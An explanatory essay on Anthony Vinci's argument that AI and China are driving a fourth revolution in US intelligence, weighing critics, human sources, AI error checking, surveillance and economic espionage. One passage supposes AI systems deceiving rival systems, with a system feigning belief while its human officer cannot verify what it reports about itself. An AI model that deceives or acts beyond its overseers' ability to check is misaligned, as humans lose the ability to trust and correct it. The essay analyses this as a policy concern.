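# Anthony Vinci on AI and the future of espionage

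## Who is Anthony Vinci, and what does he mean by a fourth intelligence revolution?

Anthony Vinci is a former US intelligence officer who became a technology executive. From 2017 to 2019 he was the first chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and other location data for the US government. His book *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution* (Henry Holt, October 2025) divides modern American intelligence into four periods. He argues that each began when a new enemy and a new technology forced the spy agencies to change, and that the present one began with China and artificial intelligence. He thinks this period will bring the biggest change because it involves companies and ordinary citizens as well as governments.

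### What the agencies do

A Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, known together as the intelligence community. The agencies specialise largely by source. The CIA specialises in human intelligence, which is secret information from people. Its case officers find, recruit and run these sources. Vinci was a case officer, and in *New Frontiers in Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion in late 2025, he said he had been a "paid criminal" because his government sent him abroad to break another country's laws and talk its most trusted people into treason. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Open-source intelligence comes from public or commercially available information, so private citizens can produce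 it too.

Two more terms matter for Vinci's argument. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, blocking or deceiving an adversary's spies. An information operation is an organised attempt to change what a target population believes or does.

Whatever the source, practitioners describe the work as an intelligence cycle in which agencies collect information, process it into usable form, analyse it, and distribute the result to decision-makers. Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, writes in *A Revolution in Intelligence Affairs?* that the standard diagrams start one step earlier, with requirements, the list of things policymakers want to know. He thinks starting there made some sense when the United States had one overarching and very secretive foe.

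NGA handles geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and location data. Robert Cardillo, the director who hired Vinci, started out as an imagery analyst in 1983. He told the same panel that the clearance, the question, the satellite that supplied the picture and the answer were all top secret then. He estimates that 80 per cent or more of geospatial material is now openly available. The agency's advantage used to come from owning pictures nobody else had, and now it must come from analysis. Much of Vinci's argument seems to extend that problem from one agency to the whole country.

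### Career

Vinci's early scholarship was about non-state armed groups. His doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Warlords in the international order* (2007), examined how warlords deal with governments and other outside powers. He used neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states, with no authority above them, look after their own survival and balance against one another's power, and set aside the long-running debate over whether greed or grievance drives such groups. Neorealists had applied the theory to states, but Vinci argued that it also fits warlords, because they control their own fiefdoms, answer to nobody and want to survive, and so they build up strength at home, make alliances and go to war much as states do. He applied this argument to the Somali warlords' dealings with the United Nations and Ethiopia, and to the Lord's Resistance Army's dealings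 with Uganda, Sudan and a southern Sudanese rebel movement. His book *Armed Groups and the Balance of Power* (2009) extended the argument to al-Qaeda.

Two approaches from Vinci's doctoral thesis recur in his later work, though it is easy to make too much of a thesis. He explains events by the balance of power between rivals, and he includes non-government actors in a field that other people reserve for governments.

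Vinci joined the intelligence world after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The podcast True Spies (2025) identifies him as a former case officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Cold War veterans trained him, but he then went straight to Iraq, where the targets were insurgents in a war zone and little of the job resembled what his teachers had done. He left to run a technology company. George Mason University's biography, *Anthony Vinci*, names two that he founded: Findyr, which crowdsources data from around the world, and Leviathan Analytics, which applied AI to geospatial data. By the time he returned to intelligence, at NGA, AI and China had changed the work again. On the podcast From the Crows' Nest, he said that seeing so much change in a fairly short career drove him to write the book.

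After NGA he worked in finance, at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and the investment firm Cerberus. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists him in its profile *Anthony Vinci* as an adjunct senior fellow and as co-founder and chief executive of Vico, an AI company that sells analysis tools to decision-makers in finance and national security. In *Q&A with Anthony Vinci* (2025), he told Deborah Kalb that stock traders once read everything they could about a company, but that from around the 1980s hedge funds used machines to do this reading, and their competitors soon had to follow. He expects the same to happen with spy agencies. Vico gives him a commercial stake in being right about this, and he told Kalb that the company is his way of practising what the book preaches.

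### The four periods

Vinci counts a change as a revolution when it alters what intelligence does, whom it targets, how the process works and who takes part.

Americans had spied before the Second World War, as when George Washington ran agents, but mainly in wartime and without a permanent central service. To fight the Axis powers, Franklin Roosevelt and William Donovan created the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), which Vinci calls the "big bang" of American intelligence. It combined operations, research and analysis in one organisation and reported to the president, whereas earlier spies had reported to generals. But it had no established role in peacetime. Harry Truman closed it in 1945, and the country had no central agency until 1947. Vinci thinks Americans were long reluctant to keep a permanent service because they distrusted intelligence officers, and that this distrust has never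 quite gone away.

By then the adversary was the Soviet Union, whose KGB was, in his words, "very, very good at its job". The United States responded by creating permanent, professional agencies, first the CIA and later the NSA and the DIA. He calls this the golden age and argues that its own success ended it. The agencies became so good at compartmenting information, or letting people see only what their task required, that they stopped sharing it with one another. He says an FBI officer who asked the CIA for help in 1998 would have been told to "go pound sand". The agencies also remained focused on nation-states and had only a very small counterterrorism centre. This allowed al-Qaeda, a loose network that could never have faced American power directly, to get past them.

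After 2001 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to make the agencies share information, and intelligence work spread to parts of government that had hardly thought of themselves as doing it. Rebecca Weiner, a deputy commissioner of the New York police, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that before the attacks her department would not have said it had a real intelligence collection apparatus. The technology of this period, which Vinci calls the chaos age, was the network. Terrorists adopted the internet and the mobile phone, and the agencies had to learn to follow them there. Vinci overstated the novelty when he spoke to Kalb of the "birth of the Intelligence Community" after 9/11. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981 already used that name and listed the intelligence branches of the FBI and the Treasury among the members. The reforms added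 a director above them and pressure to cooperate.

The post-9/11 system also had a weakness, on which Vinci bases his case for a fourth revolution. It extended across the whole government but no further, and its focus remained mostly political and military. China, he argues, knows that it cannot beat the United States head-on in those fields and so competes in others. It steals intellectual property, directs its companies in ways that Washington cannot direct American ones, and collects scientific information on a huge scale. He cites a figure of 100,000 collectors of open-source science and technology information. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he attributes it to what "some people have written about" and gives no American figure for comparison, saying only that the American effort is nowhere near as large.

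The threat in the fourth period is again a state, as in the Cold War, but this one has an economy nearly the size of America's. In One Decision's *Why AI Is Making Espionage Much More Dangerous* (2026), Vinci called it the most powerful adversary the country has ever faced, and AI one of the biggest technological changes in history, if not the biggest. No institution yet counters the combination of this adversary and AI as the CIA countered the KGB. Vinci recommends that the agencies treat economics and science as seriously as armies, hand much of the intelligence cycle to AI, and work with companies, nonprofits and private citizens as parts of one system.

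### The book and its reception

Vinci calls the spread of intelligence tools and tasks from governments to companies and citizens the democratization of intelligence, and he means it in two senses. First, foreign services now collect data on everybody and aim information operations at them. Second, anybody with a computer can do work that once needed an agency, as the volunteers and journalists around the investigative site Bellingcat have done with evidence of war crimes. The book's most debatable claim is that "we must all become spies", using the second development to counter the first.

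Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's general counsel from 2015 to 2020, outlines the book in *From OSS to AI*, his review for the national security site The Cipher Brief. The book opens with a short history of the intelligence agencies, from Hitler to the Soviet arms race to terrorism. Several chapters on China follow, including one about TikTok. Another chapter covers businesses that now match or outdo governments at collecting information, and in it Vinci proposes a National Economic Defense Center to coordinate the government's economic intelligence. Later chapters cover genetic engineering and AI, including the autonomous weapons of the war in Ukraine. The AI chapter is titled "Singularity War". A chapter near the end, "Intelligence 4.0", covers what the country should do, and the conclusion discusses the role of citizens.

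Reviews have been mostly positive. Booksellers' pages for Vinci's book carry the line "A Financial Times best book of the year", along with praise from the former national security adviser H.R. McMaster. Gerstell calls the book excellent and well written, recommends it to students, general readers and congressional staff, and gives it The Cipher Brief's top rating of four trench coats. In his review (2026) for The Military Reading Room, Phil Gentile says the book's real purpose is its appeal to citizens, and that the future of the agencies serves to introduce it. Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's MI6, told Vinci on One Decision that he broadly accepted the idea of a fourth revolution but still saw value in a human source who can explain a system from the inside, and Vinci agreed. In *The Vinci Code*, the host of Keen On America reacted to the argument more than he rebutted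 it, calling it Cold War paranoia in layers and writing, "I'm not buying it".

Gerstell likes the book, which gives his reservations more weight. He thinks Vinci treats China as an "existential threat" and says too little about its being an indispensable trading partner, which creates some opportunities for American spies but also makes their operations riskier. Most of the examples come from space imagery, as might be expected from a former NGA official, and the book covers the kinds of work done by the NSA and CIA in less depth. It also went to press too early to address President Trump's changes to the agencies. Gerstell adds that people in the field will find its thesis familiar.

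### A break or a continuation?

That last complaint is directly relevant to the word "fourth". Gerstell points to the political scientist Amy Zegart's *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022), which covered many of the same topics, and to his own 2019 *New York Times* article on how the digital revolution would force the agencies to adapt.

Treverton goes back further, writing that talk of a "revolution in intelligence affairs" has been around for a generation. He compares it to the old joke that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be. He singles out Deborah Barger's *Toward a Revolution in Intelligence Affairs*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2005, as the seminal call for such a revolution. That date fits awkwardly with Vinci's scheme because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened the same year, so people were calling for the next revolution while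 the post-9/11 one was still under way. Vinci himself used Barger's phrase in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay about machines taking over intelligence work, and only later called the change the fourth intelligence revolution.

Treverton's list of what has broken down since the Cold War also covers many of Vinci's points. He argues that the agencies' secret sources no longer deserve priority when information is everywhere. Private actors matter more; he suggests that Google is probably more important geopolitically than Spain, though American intelligence surely knows more about Spain. Counterintelligence must protect society's institutions as well as the government's. He wrote this some years before Vinci's book appeared, and he too thought the revolution was ready to happen, provided the agencies were agile enough, which he called a big "if".

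By two of Vinci's four criteria, whom intelligence targets and who takes part in it, the fourth revolution looks like a continuation of the third. His standard examples of foreign services targeting the general public are bulk thefts of personal data and Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and neither needed modern AI. The change in who takes part didn't need it either, since Bellingcat dates from 2014. Both changes grew out of the internet, which Vinci treats as the technology of the third revolution.

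Earlier machines gathered and sorted material for a human analyst to interpret, and Vinci claims that AI now does the interpreting. He told Kalb that when he tried to automate analysis at NGA, the technology "was not quite ready", but by October 2025 the agency's director was talking of published reports that "no human hands have touched". If that becomes the normal way to produce intelligence, it will be a bigger break in how the work is done than the OSS or the post-9/11 reforms were. But that break is narrower and more recent than the revolution Vinci describes, which also includes a rivalry and a loss of privacy that were already well under way.

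The fourth period also differs in kind from the first three, which Vinci could identify by looking back at what the government had built in response to a threat. For the fourth, he can point to the threat and the technology, but the response is still mostly a proposal. The CIA did set up a China Mission Center in 2021, but that was a reorganisation inside one agency, a much smaller change than the creation of the OSS. So when Vinci calls the present a revolution, he is partly predicting one and partly trying to bring it about.

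## How does Vinci expect AI to change spying?

Vinci expects AI to take over most of the intelligence cycle. He also expects machines, so far the tools of intelligence work, to become its customers and targets. He first made this forecast more than two years before ChatGPT came out, in *The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs* (2020), the *Foreign Affairs* essay in which he used Barger's phrase. He has since changed his mind about how much work will be left for people.

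### Machines that spy on machines

Vinci's forecast starts with satellites, drones, cameras and phones producing more data than people can look at. Software therefore has to sort the data first, though a person still reads the result. With autonomous weapons, no person reads it. A drone that chooses its own route needs the current location of the enemy's air defences, and a report that one officer writes and another approves would arrive too late, so the drone has to get its intelligence directly from another machine. Machines then become what the trade calls consumers of intelligence, and in some cases they make the decisions too. They also become targets of espionage, because an adversary who wants to know what will happen next has to find out what the machines have detected and how they choose.

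Vinci wrote that spying by machines would still ultimately be about relations between people, and that the work would still consist of stealing and protecting secrets. But he thought machine-run intelligence would operate faster and on a larger scale than human-run intelligence could, and that nobody could stop the change. He argued that US agencies had to embrace it, and reorganise themselves to do so, or risk losing their advantage.

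The argument that spying needs AI for its speed is convincing for air defence, missile warning and cyber operations, where seconds matter. It is weaker when a president has two weeks to decide on sanctions, or when a foreign leader is still making up his mind at human speed. Much of what the agencies write is for policymakers like that president, about people like that foreign leader. If AI takes over that work, it will be because AI is cheaper or better, which is a separate claim from the one about speed.

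By late 2025 Vinci had put a date on his forecast. He predicted that within five years AI would have touched more than 90 per cent of all intelligence, according to JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), an electronic-warfare magazine's summary of his From the Crows' Nest interview. "Touched" is a low bar, since a report would qualify if software had translated one of its sources. He also cited a report that Chinese hackers had used AI to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. That is better evidence for his view, because the AI did most of the spying in that campaign.

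### Deception between machines

To show how he expects AI to change spying, Vinci gives the example of one AI system feeding false data to another, which detects the deception and pretends not to have noticed.

Suppose one navy's system sends out fake signals that place a group of ships two hundred miles from where they are. If a rival's surveillance system accepts the signals, it sends its drones to the wrong stretch of sea. If it spots the fakes and ignores them, the first navy sees that no drones have moved and learns that the trick failed. The rival does best by spotting the fakes and sending a few drones anyway. The first navy then thinks the trick worked and keeps sending fakes, which the rival can study for clues to what the first navy wants to hide.

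Intelligence services have long used human agents to deceive their rivals. In the Second World War, British officers turned German spies and sent Berlin false reports through them. The deception Vinci describes is much faster, and it may involve no person who would get suspicious when everything goes well.

But drones that patrol an empty sea for show cannot patrol anywhere else, so a deceiver can test whether the rival really believes a lie by choosing one that takes many drones to act on. Pretending also creates a problem on the rival's own side, which may be the hardest practical problem in the forecast. The rival's system has to keep two pictures of the sea, one that it relies on and one that it acts out, and an officer watching the drones cannot tell from their movements whether the system is fooling the enemy or has been fooled itself. He has to trust what the system reports about itself,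 and at machine speed he has no time to check.

### The comparison with trading

Vinci described certain hedge funds to Kalb as a precedent for spy agencies. These funds do quantitative trading, in which computers find patterns in market data and bet on them.

The comparison explains well why agencies might feel forced to adopt AI, but it leaves out a large part of why machines became good at trading. Every prediction in a market makes or loses money, usually soon. A fund that makes thousands of small bets a week quickly learns which of its models work and drops the others. An agency that predicts whether China will attack Taiwan within five years may wait five years for a single result. Some questions, such as what a dead leader intended, may never be answered. Vinci told One Decision that the best use of intelligence is to keep a country out of wars, but when a warning does that, the prediction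 can look wrong because the war doesn't happen.

Other intelligence questions are like trades in that they soon have a clear answer, such as whether a ship will leave port this week. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues for treating far more intelligence work this way, with AI continuously updating numerical probabilities in place of occasional written reports. The article draws on Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who tried to standardize the meaning of words like "probable", and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied unusually accurate forecasters. Neither could run such a system continuously and at scale, but AI might make that possible. The agencies would then have many more scored predictions to learn from. But updating a five-year forecast every hour doesn't show any sooner whether it was right, and a model with an excellent record on ship movements may still be poor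 at judging a rare event like a war.

Thomas Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) tells a similar story about betting on horses, where gamblers compete only against one another. The best bettors once relied on instinct and could see that a horse was sick or slightly injured. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models beat them and made enormous profits. Now every serious bettor has the models and the odds already reflect them, so Mulligan thinks the remaining advantage increasingly comes from instinct again. He cites a documented case of the profits but gives no figures for the return of instinct, so that claim is less well supported. If he is right, Vinci's comparison gives agencies a reason to adopt AI, but not to expect a lasting lead from it.

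### Going "all in"

In the 2020 essay, Vinci thought machines were unlikely to match human creativity soon. At the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2025, an audience member told the panel much the same, saying that computers are good at volume and calculation, and people at creativity and intuition. Vinci replied that he used to think so too, but that the technology had moved very fast. He now thought AI was already creative, and expected it to have intuition "at some level" in the near term. As evidence, he said that ChatGPT sometimes offers an idea the user hadn't thought of. From this everyday example, he concluded that tools would come to do essentially every part of intelligence work and that the analyst's role would change radically.

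By 2026 Vinci was urging American intelligence "to go all in" on AI, according to an interview summarised in Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026). In his plan, AI collects, processes, analyses and distributes the intelligence, and people mainly do quality control, with senior analysts checking the AI's products much as they check a junior analyst's work today. He sees this as urgent partly because AI gives an advantage to a service that gathers everything first and sorts it afterwards, which is how he describes China's.

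Cardillo, Vinci's old boss, would divide the work differently. He told the same panel that some NGA staff had pictured Vinci arriving in a dark cloak with a scythe to get rid of all the humans. He told the staff that machines should work out what, where and when, at a volume no staff could manage, and that people should check those answers and then take on the harder questions of why and what next. He cited chess, in which a computer beat Garry Kasparov but a master working with a computer beat either one alone. That lesson was fair twenty years ago, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so the example now supports Vinci's view more than Cardillo's.

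Vinci joked in reply that he might be wearing the cloak after all, and his business interests are consistent with that. *From Classified to Commercial* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes his company Vico as a platform that helps people forecast future events. Forecasting addresses "what next", one of the two questions Cardillo wants to keep for people. The CIA's public position seems closer to Cardillo's. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts.

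Weiner, the New York police official on the panel, hoped that AI would soon help with the volume of material, but doubted that it would begin to displace analysts' judgments within "at least year or two, or maybe five". Her department had just dealt with a wave of hoax threats on election day, which came with sophisticated-looking propaganda in the name of ISIS. Her staff knew the propaganda was fake because it included al-Qaeda material, which no ISIS magazine would carry. This example may not support her very well, since a model trained on many jihadist magazines could probably spot the same mistake. Her case is stronger on intent. Her job is to stop attacks before they happen, and whether an angry man means what he posts online may depend on things he has told only one friend, which better analysis of the posts won't reveal.

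### Human sources

That friend is a human source, and the most developed reply to Vinci's forecast concerns the value of such sources. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer in Latin America, published it in the CIA's journal in March 2026. He agrees that AI will transform human intelligence but argues that human intelligence will also become more important as a result.

One of his reasons is that AI makes technical collection cheap, so rivals end up with much the same capabilities. Anybody can already order commercial satellite pictures that show details about 30 centimetres across. Advantage then has to come from information that is still hard to get, such as a leader's intentions or data on computers with no outside connection. Mulligan's claim is about marginal value, so it could hold even if AI produced better intelligence overall than human agents did.

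Human agents could also help against machine deception. Suppose a hostile country's counterintelligence service used AI to add ten convincing fakes for every real phone call between officials that was worth intercepting. Only one intercepted call in eleven would be genuine, and an eavesdropper who couldn't tell them apart would be worse off than before, because the fakes would carry carefully chosen lies. A human agent in the right office might have no idea what anybody said on the phone but know which calls took place, which would make the interception useful again. The same agent could help with Vinci's duelling AI systems, where everything also arrives through a channel the enemy can fake.

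Mulligan's remaining reason is that if people can no longer trust a voice on the phone, and AI also weakens encryption, the old methods of passing secrets by hand look better. In a dead drop, for example, an agent leaves material in a hiding place for the case officer to collect.

Mulligan says these arguments are largely independent, so one could fail without the others failing. But they all require case officers to recruit and run agents without being caught, and he describes how AI could prevent that. Cameras with facial recognition can identify a stranger who brushes past a suspected officer, and small drones can cover every exit of a building. He answers that surveillance has limits, since a security service cannot investigate everyone who drops a paper cup, even if one cup in a million has a memory card glued inside. But it can investigate every cup dropped by a known intelligence officer,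 so a lot depends on keeping officers' identities secret. AI may reduce the number of human sources the agencies have, while making each one more valuable.

Vinci had already conceded much of this. Two months before Mulligan's article came out, he told One Decision that human intelligence might become the most valuable kind. He said that if machines run the operations, a case officer can get around them by recruiting the engineer who built them. If nobody trusts electronic messages, officers will have to win people's trust in person and in their own language, and agencies may need many more officers. Mulligan also wants officers to pursue people who work on AI, and suggests that some who care little about rivalry with China might respond to an appeal about AI safety. But Vinci thinks the days of running an agent with chalk marks are "pretty much over", while Mulligan expects such methods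 to come back.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with a plan in which AI does the collecting, unless Vinci mainly means technical collection. The book's reliance on satellite imagery, which Gerstell noticed, may explain the discrepancy, because imagery suits AI unusually well. Imagery is plentiful, and a supervisor can check a count of aircraft against the picture. The Cipher Brief's article on speed says that signals and open-source intelligence also suit AI because they are rich in data and easy to measure, but that secret operations and rigorous analysis are harder to speed up. A forecast that generalises from imagery will tend to be too optimistic about secret operations and analysis.

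### Can people check the machines?

When interviewers raise AI's errors, Vinci accepts that it still hallucinates, or states false things as fact, but replies, "So do people." People also can't keep up with the data. His plan relies on senior analysts to catch the mistakes, so it matters how often models make them and whether a reader can spot them.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, which tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and business and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right; the rest are refusals and partial answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon 11 per cent. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's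 new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy on the test, but a model can score very well on accuracy and still often guess instead of declining to answer.

The firm's scores for an earlier Claude model indicate how many false answers a checker would face. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the October results, answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22 per cent wrong, which is more than two-thirds of the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and low hallucination rate imply about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Leaving out partial answers, about one in four of Fable's answers was false, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's.

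These questions are difficult, and the models answer them from memory. An agency's system would have access to the relevant documents and ought to do better. The difference between the models still matters for Vinci's plan, because a confident wrong answer, unlike a refusal, doesn't show the senior analyst where the gap is. An agency that relies on human checking might sensibly choose the model that gets fewer answers right but declines to answer instead of guessing.

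Even then, the checkers may not catch many mistakes. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. People make mistakes too, but a senior analyst can often spot a junior's from clumsy reasoning or vague sourcing, while a model writes its mistakes as fluently as everything else. A single model used across an agency may also repeat the same mistake in every report, whereas twenty junior analysts would make different ones.

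AI can produce reports far faster than senior analysts can read them. If the analysts check every report, the agency can work only as fast as they do, and it loses much of what it gained by fully adopting AI. If they check only a sample, most reports go out without human review, which might be fine for counting ships but reckless for a judgment about war.

The people who check AI's work will also need training. Today's senior analysts learned by doing the junior work that Vinci wants to hand to machines. He told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that schools faced a similar problem with calculators. Children still learn long division, although they will never need it, because it prepares them for higher mathematics. Analysts could likewise learn to do analysis that AI does better, so that somebody can still sit with a president and explain why something is happening.

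The comparison with long division makes the problem look easier than it is. A calculator is almost never wrong, so nobody learns long division to catch its errors, but catching errors is the main job Vinci leaves to analysts. Long division also takes a few months of school, while an intelligence analyst needs years of practice on real questions, including making some wrong judgments and finding out why they were wrong. An agency that followed Vinci's advice would have to pay for those years of practice even though a machine could do the work faster, and budget officials would probably be tempted to cut them.

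## How would he answer Chinese spying, and what would that mean for privacy?

Vinci's urgency about AI comes partly from his belief that it suits China's way of spying better than America's. He calls the American approach reconnaissance, in which agencies collect information to answer a policymaker's question. He calls the Chinese approach surveillance. In Small Wars Journal's summary, China gathers all the information it can, including on its own citizens, then searches it for anything valuable.

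On *From the Crows' Nest*, Vinci told a story from the trade about three countries that want sand from a foreign beach. The Americans launch a billion-dollar satellite to analyze the sand's chemistry. The Russians send commandos from a submarine at night to fetch a cupful. The Chinese send a thousand tourists to spend the day on the beach, and an intelligence service wrings out their towels when they get home. He admitted that the story was a little loose.

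Intelligence services that tried to collect everything used to end up with more than they could read. A service that recorded a million phone calls needed thousands of listeners, and most of the calls went unheard. AI can transcribe, translate and search those calls, which makes a mostly useless collection valuable. AI helps less when a service collects narrowly, because the main difficulty is then often obtaining the one document it wants.

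That contrast is too simple, though. According to ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a think-tank report on Chinese economic espionage, insiders in American companies still do the most damage. It cites the cases of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, and Xiaorong You, a chemist who worked at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical. Both cases involved particular trade secrets and a person with access to them, so both count as reconnaissance in Vinci's sense.

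American agencies have also collected data in bulk. Timothy Edgar, a former privacy official inside the intelligence community, writes in Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016) that the government was gathering immense amounts of data at home and abroad, including data about Americans. He was surprised by the scale, and just as surprised by how seriously his colleagues took the rules on using the data. China and the United States may differ less in how much data they want than in whether anyone can order them to stop collecting it.

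### How many false alarms?

Sifting could also flag far more innocent people than spies, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 of the 340 million people in the United States secretly work for a foreign service, and an AI filter catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It would find 9,900 agents and flag 3.4 million innocent people, or about 343 for every agent. If an investigator could clear one person a day, clearing them all would take about 15,000 investigators a year. Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would produce 34,000 false alarms, more than three for each real agent.

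Those numbers are a serious problem for a government trying to catch spies among its own people, because it has to follow up every alarm, and each false one intrudes on an innocent person. They matter much less to a foreign service looking for recruits, which can rank the same population by debts and access to jet engine designs, approach the fifty most promising people, and ignore the rest. So Vinci has a point about AI and mass collection, but they mainly help the attacker, and the United States wouldn't get the same benefit from watching its own citizens.

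American experience supports the same conclusion. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who helped reporters interpret the NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, argues that the agency's mass surveillance was ineffective and made the country less secure, according to FAS's review of his book *Data and Goliath*. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

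Vinci doesn't propose that America copy China. In a spring 2026 Atlantik-Brücke interview, *It's the job of the state to secure society*, he listed "dystopian levels of total surveillance" among the dangers of powerful AI. He complains that China is already exporting such a system.

### Salt Typhoon and TikTok

Vinci told One Decision that China's government watches its own population to control it and now spies on foreign populations to influence them. Ordinary people make good targets because they have no classified systems protecting them and, in a democracy, they hold the power. His main evidence is a hacking campaign and an app.

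Salt Typhoon is a group of Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone companies. Vinci said the break-ins had given China access to all Americans' telecommunications information, and added, "All of it." Small Wars Journal reports a milder version, in which the hackers collected data from nearly every American's phone.

The milder version has some support, since the New York Times reported in September 2025 that the hackers may have stolen data from almost every American. But "all of it" goes well beyond what officials have described. In November 2024 the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, along with some data that police had requested under court orders. They said the hackers had reached the private communications of only a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. Call records show who called whom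 and when, but not what they said. A pattern of calls can still reveal an affair, an illness or a journalist's source.

TikTok worries Vinci for a different reason, which is that a platform's owner can change what every user sees. In 2016 Russian operatives spread propaganda on Facebook like a "parasite", as he put it, but Facebook's American owners could remove them. In the interview, published in mid-January 2026, Vinci said China still controlled TikTok. A week later a mostly American-owned joint venture took over the app's American business, and TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept just under 20 per cent. That weakens his claim about control, though the recommendation algorithm came from ByteDance, and his worry was always about who decides what the algorithm shows.

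He also said that TikTok had been "prosecuted" for sending Americans' data, including children's, to China. The Justice Department sued TikTok in August 2024, but that was a civil case about collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which is a separate accusation from sending data to China.

After TikTok, Vinci turns to video games and education companies. He points out that Riot Games is wholly Chinese-owned, as is a large share of Epic Games, and says he believes China will eventually use such companies for influence. This could happen, since a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, but he gives no example of a game used in that way. Andrew Keen's charge of Cold War paranoia fits Vinci better when he treats Chinese ownership as proof of a plan than when he discusses Salt Typhoon. Keen wrote on Keen On America that the Chinese "might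 be hacking our data", but American officials had already said publicly that they were.

### Spying on the economy

Vinci thinks that if China competes through its companies and laboratories, American intelligence has to follow it there. FedScoop's *Does the US need an economic threat monitoring center?* describes the event, soon after he left NGA, where he first called for a National Economic Defense Center. The centre would combine the powers and expertise of many agencies, and use AI to watch for cyberespionage, theft of intellectual property and cheating by state-backed companies such as Huawei. His models were the National Counterterrorism Center and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He said the government's economic intelligence was "not even in the same league as tiny hedge funds". He returned to economic competition as one of eight co-authors of *Strategic Economics*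 (2024), published by the research organisation MITRE, and again in his book.

Of all Vinci's remedies, this one addresses the clearest need, and others see the same gap. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security site, argues that no part of the government has a full picture of adversaries' economic behavior. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a small economic security unit in 2023, but according to the article it lacks the staff, mandate and money to assemble that picture. ITIF adds that changed priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have weakened the government's ability to catch Chinese theft just as the theft has intensified.

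It also raises a problem that counterterrorism doesn't have, which is that people can make money from the intelligence. The audience at Vinci's event worried about conflicts of interest and state influence over the market. Suppose the centre learns that a subsidised Chinese company is about to halve the price of its batteries. If it tells one American manufacturer, that manufacturer gains an advantage over its American rivals. If it tells all of them, the secret probably won't last, and investors who hear it early can profit.

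Protecting American companies is also very different from stealing for them. Since 2014, presidential policy has barred the agencies from collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. Under that rule, a centre could tell a company about hackers in its network but could not pass on a Chinese rival's designs. The centre in FedScoop's account is defensive, but according to Keen's summary of the later argument, America will need to develop "capabilities in economic espionage". Vinci's case would be easier to judge if he said whether he wants to keep the 2014 rule.

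Gerstell's objection that the book treats China too simply matters most here, because China is a major trading partner as well as a rival. Vinci has since answered part of it. He told One Decision that he is a China hawk, but that economic ties make every weapon a grenade rather than a bullet, because using it also hurts the side that uses it. Cutting off semiconductors, for example, might push China to make its own sooner. He thinks some integration is good because it lowers the risk of war, and he worries about what might happen once the United States and China no longer depend on each other economically.

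He hasn't said how more economic spying would avoid pushing them apart faster. Nor has he dealt with Gerstell's worry about the risks to operations inside China. If Beijing thought that American companies were routinely passing information to a new intelligence centre, it could treat their staff in Shanghai as spies.

### Sharing secrets with outsiders

Under Vinci's plan, companies and nonprofits would both supply and receive intelligence. Some of the largest are already building their own defences. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies are recruiting from the intelligence agencies to resist foreign spies. A small supplier of aircraft parts can't afford to do that, so it would gain more from government warnings.

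Vinci told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that this kind of sharing is probably the hardest problem in his plan. After 9/11 the agencies had to learn to trust one another, but at least their staff had security clearances. Companies and nonprofits almost certainly employ foreign nationals, and he said an adversary may control some of them. He wants rules for handling secrets that extend from the agencies to private individuals, but he hasn't worked them out.

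That concern could easily become suspicion of everybody with family in China, and the beach story, with its thousand tourists, could encourage it. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. The department dropped the name after critics said the programme treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. The false-alarm calculation applies here too, because if very few Chinese students are spies, even a careful search will mostly flag innocent ones. In his remarks on sharing, Vinci discussed the danger from insiders but not the danger of wrongly accusing them.

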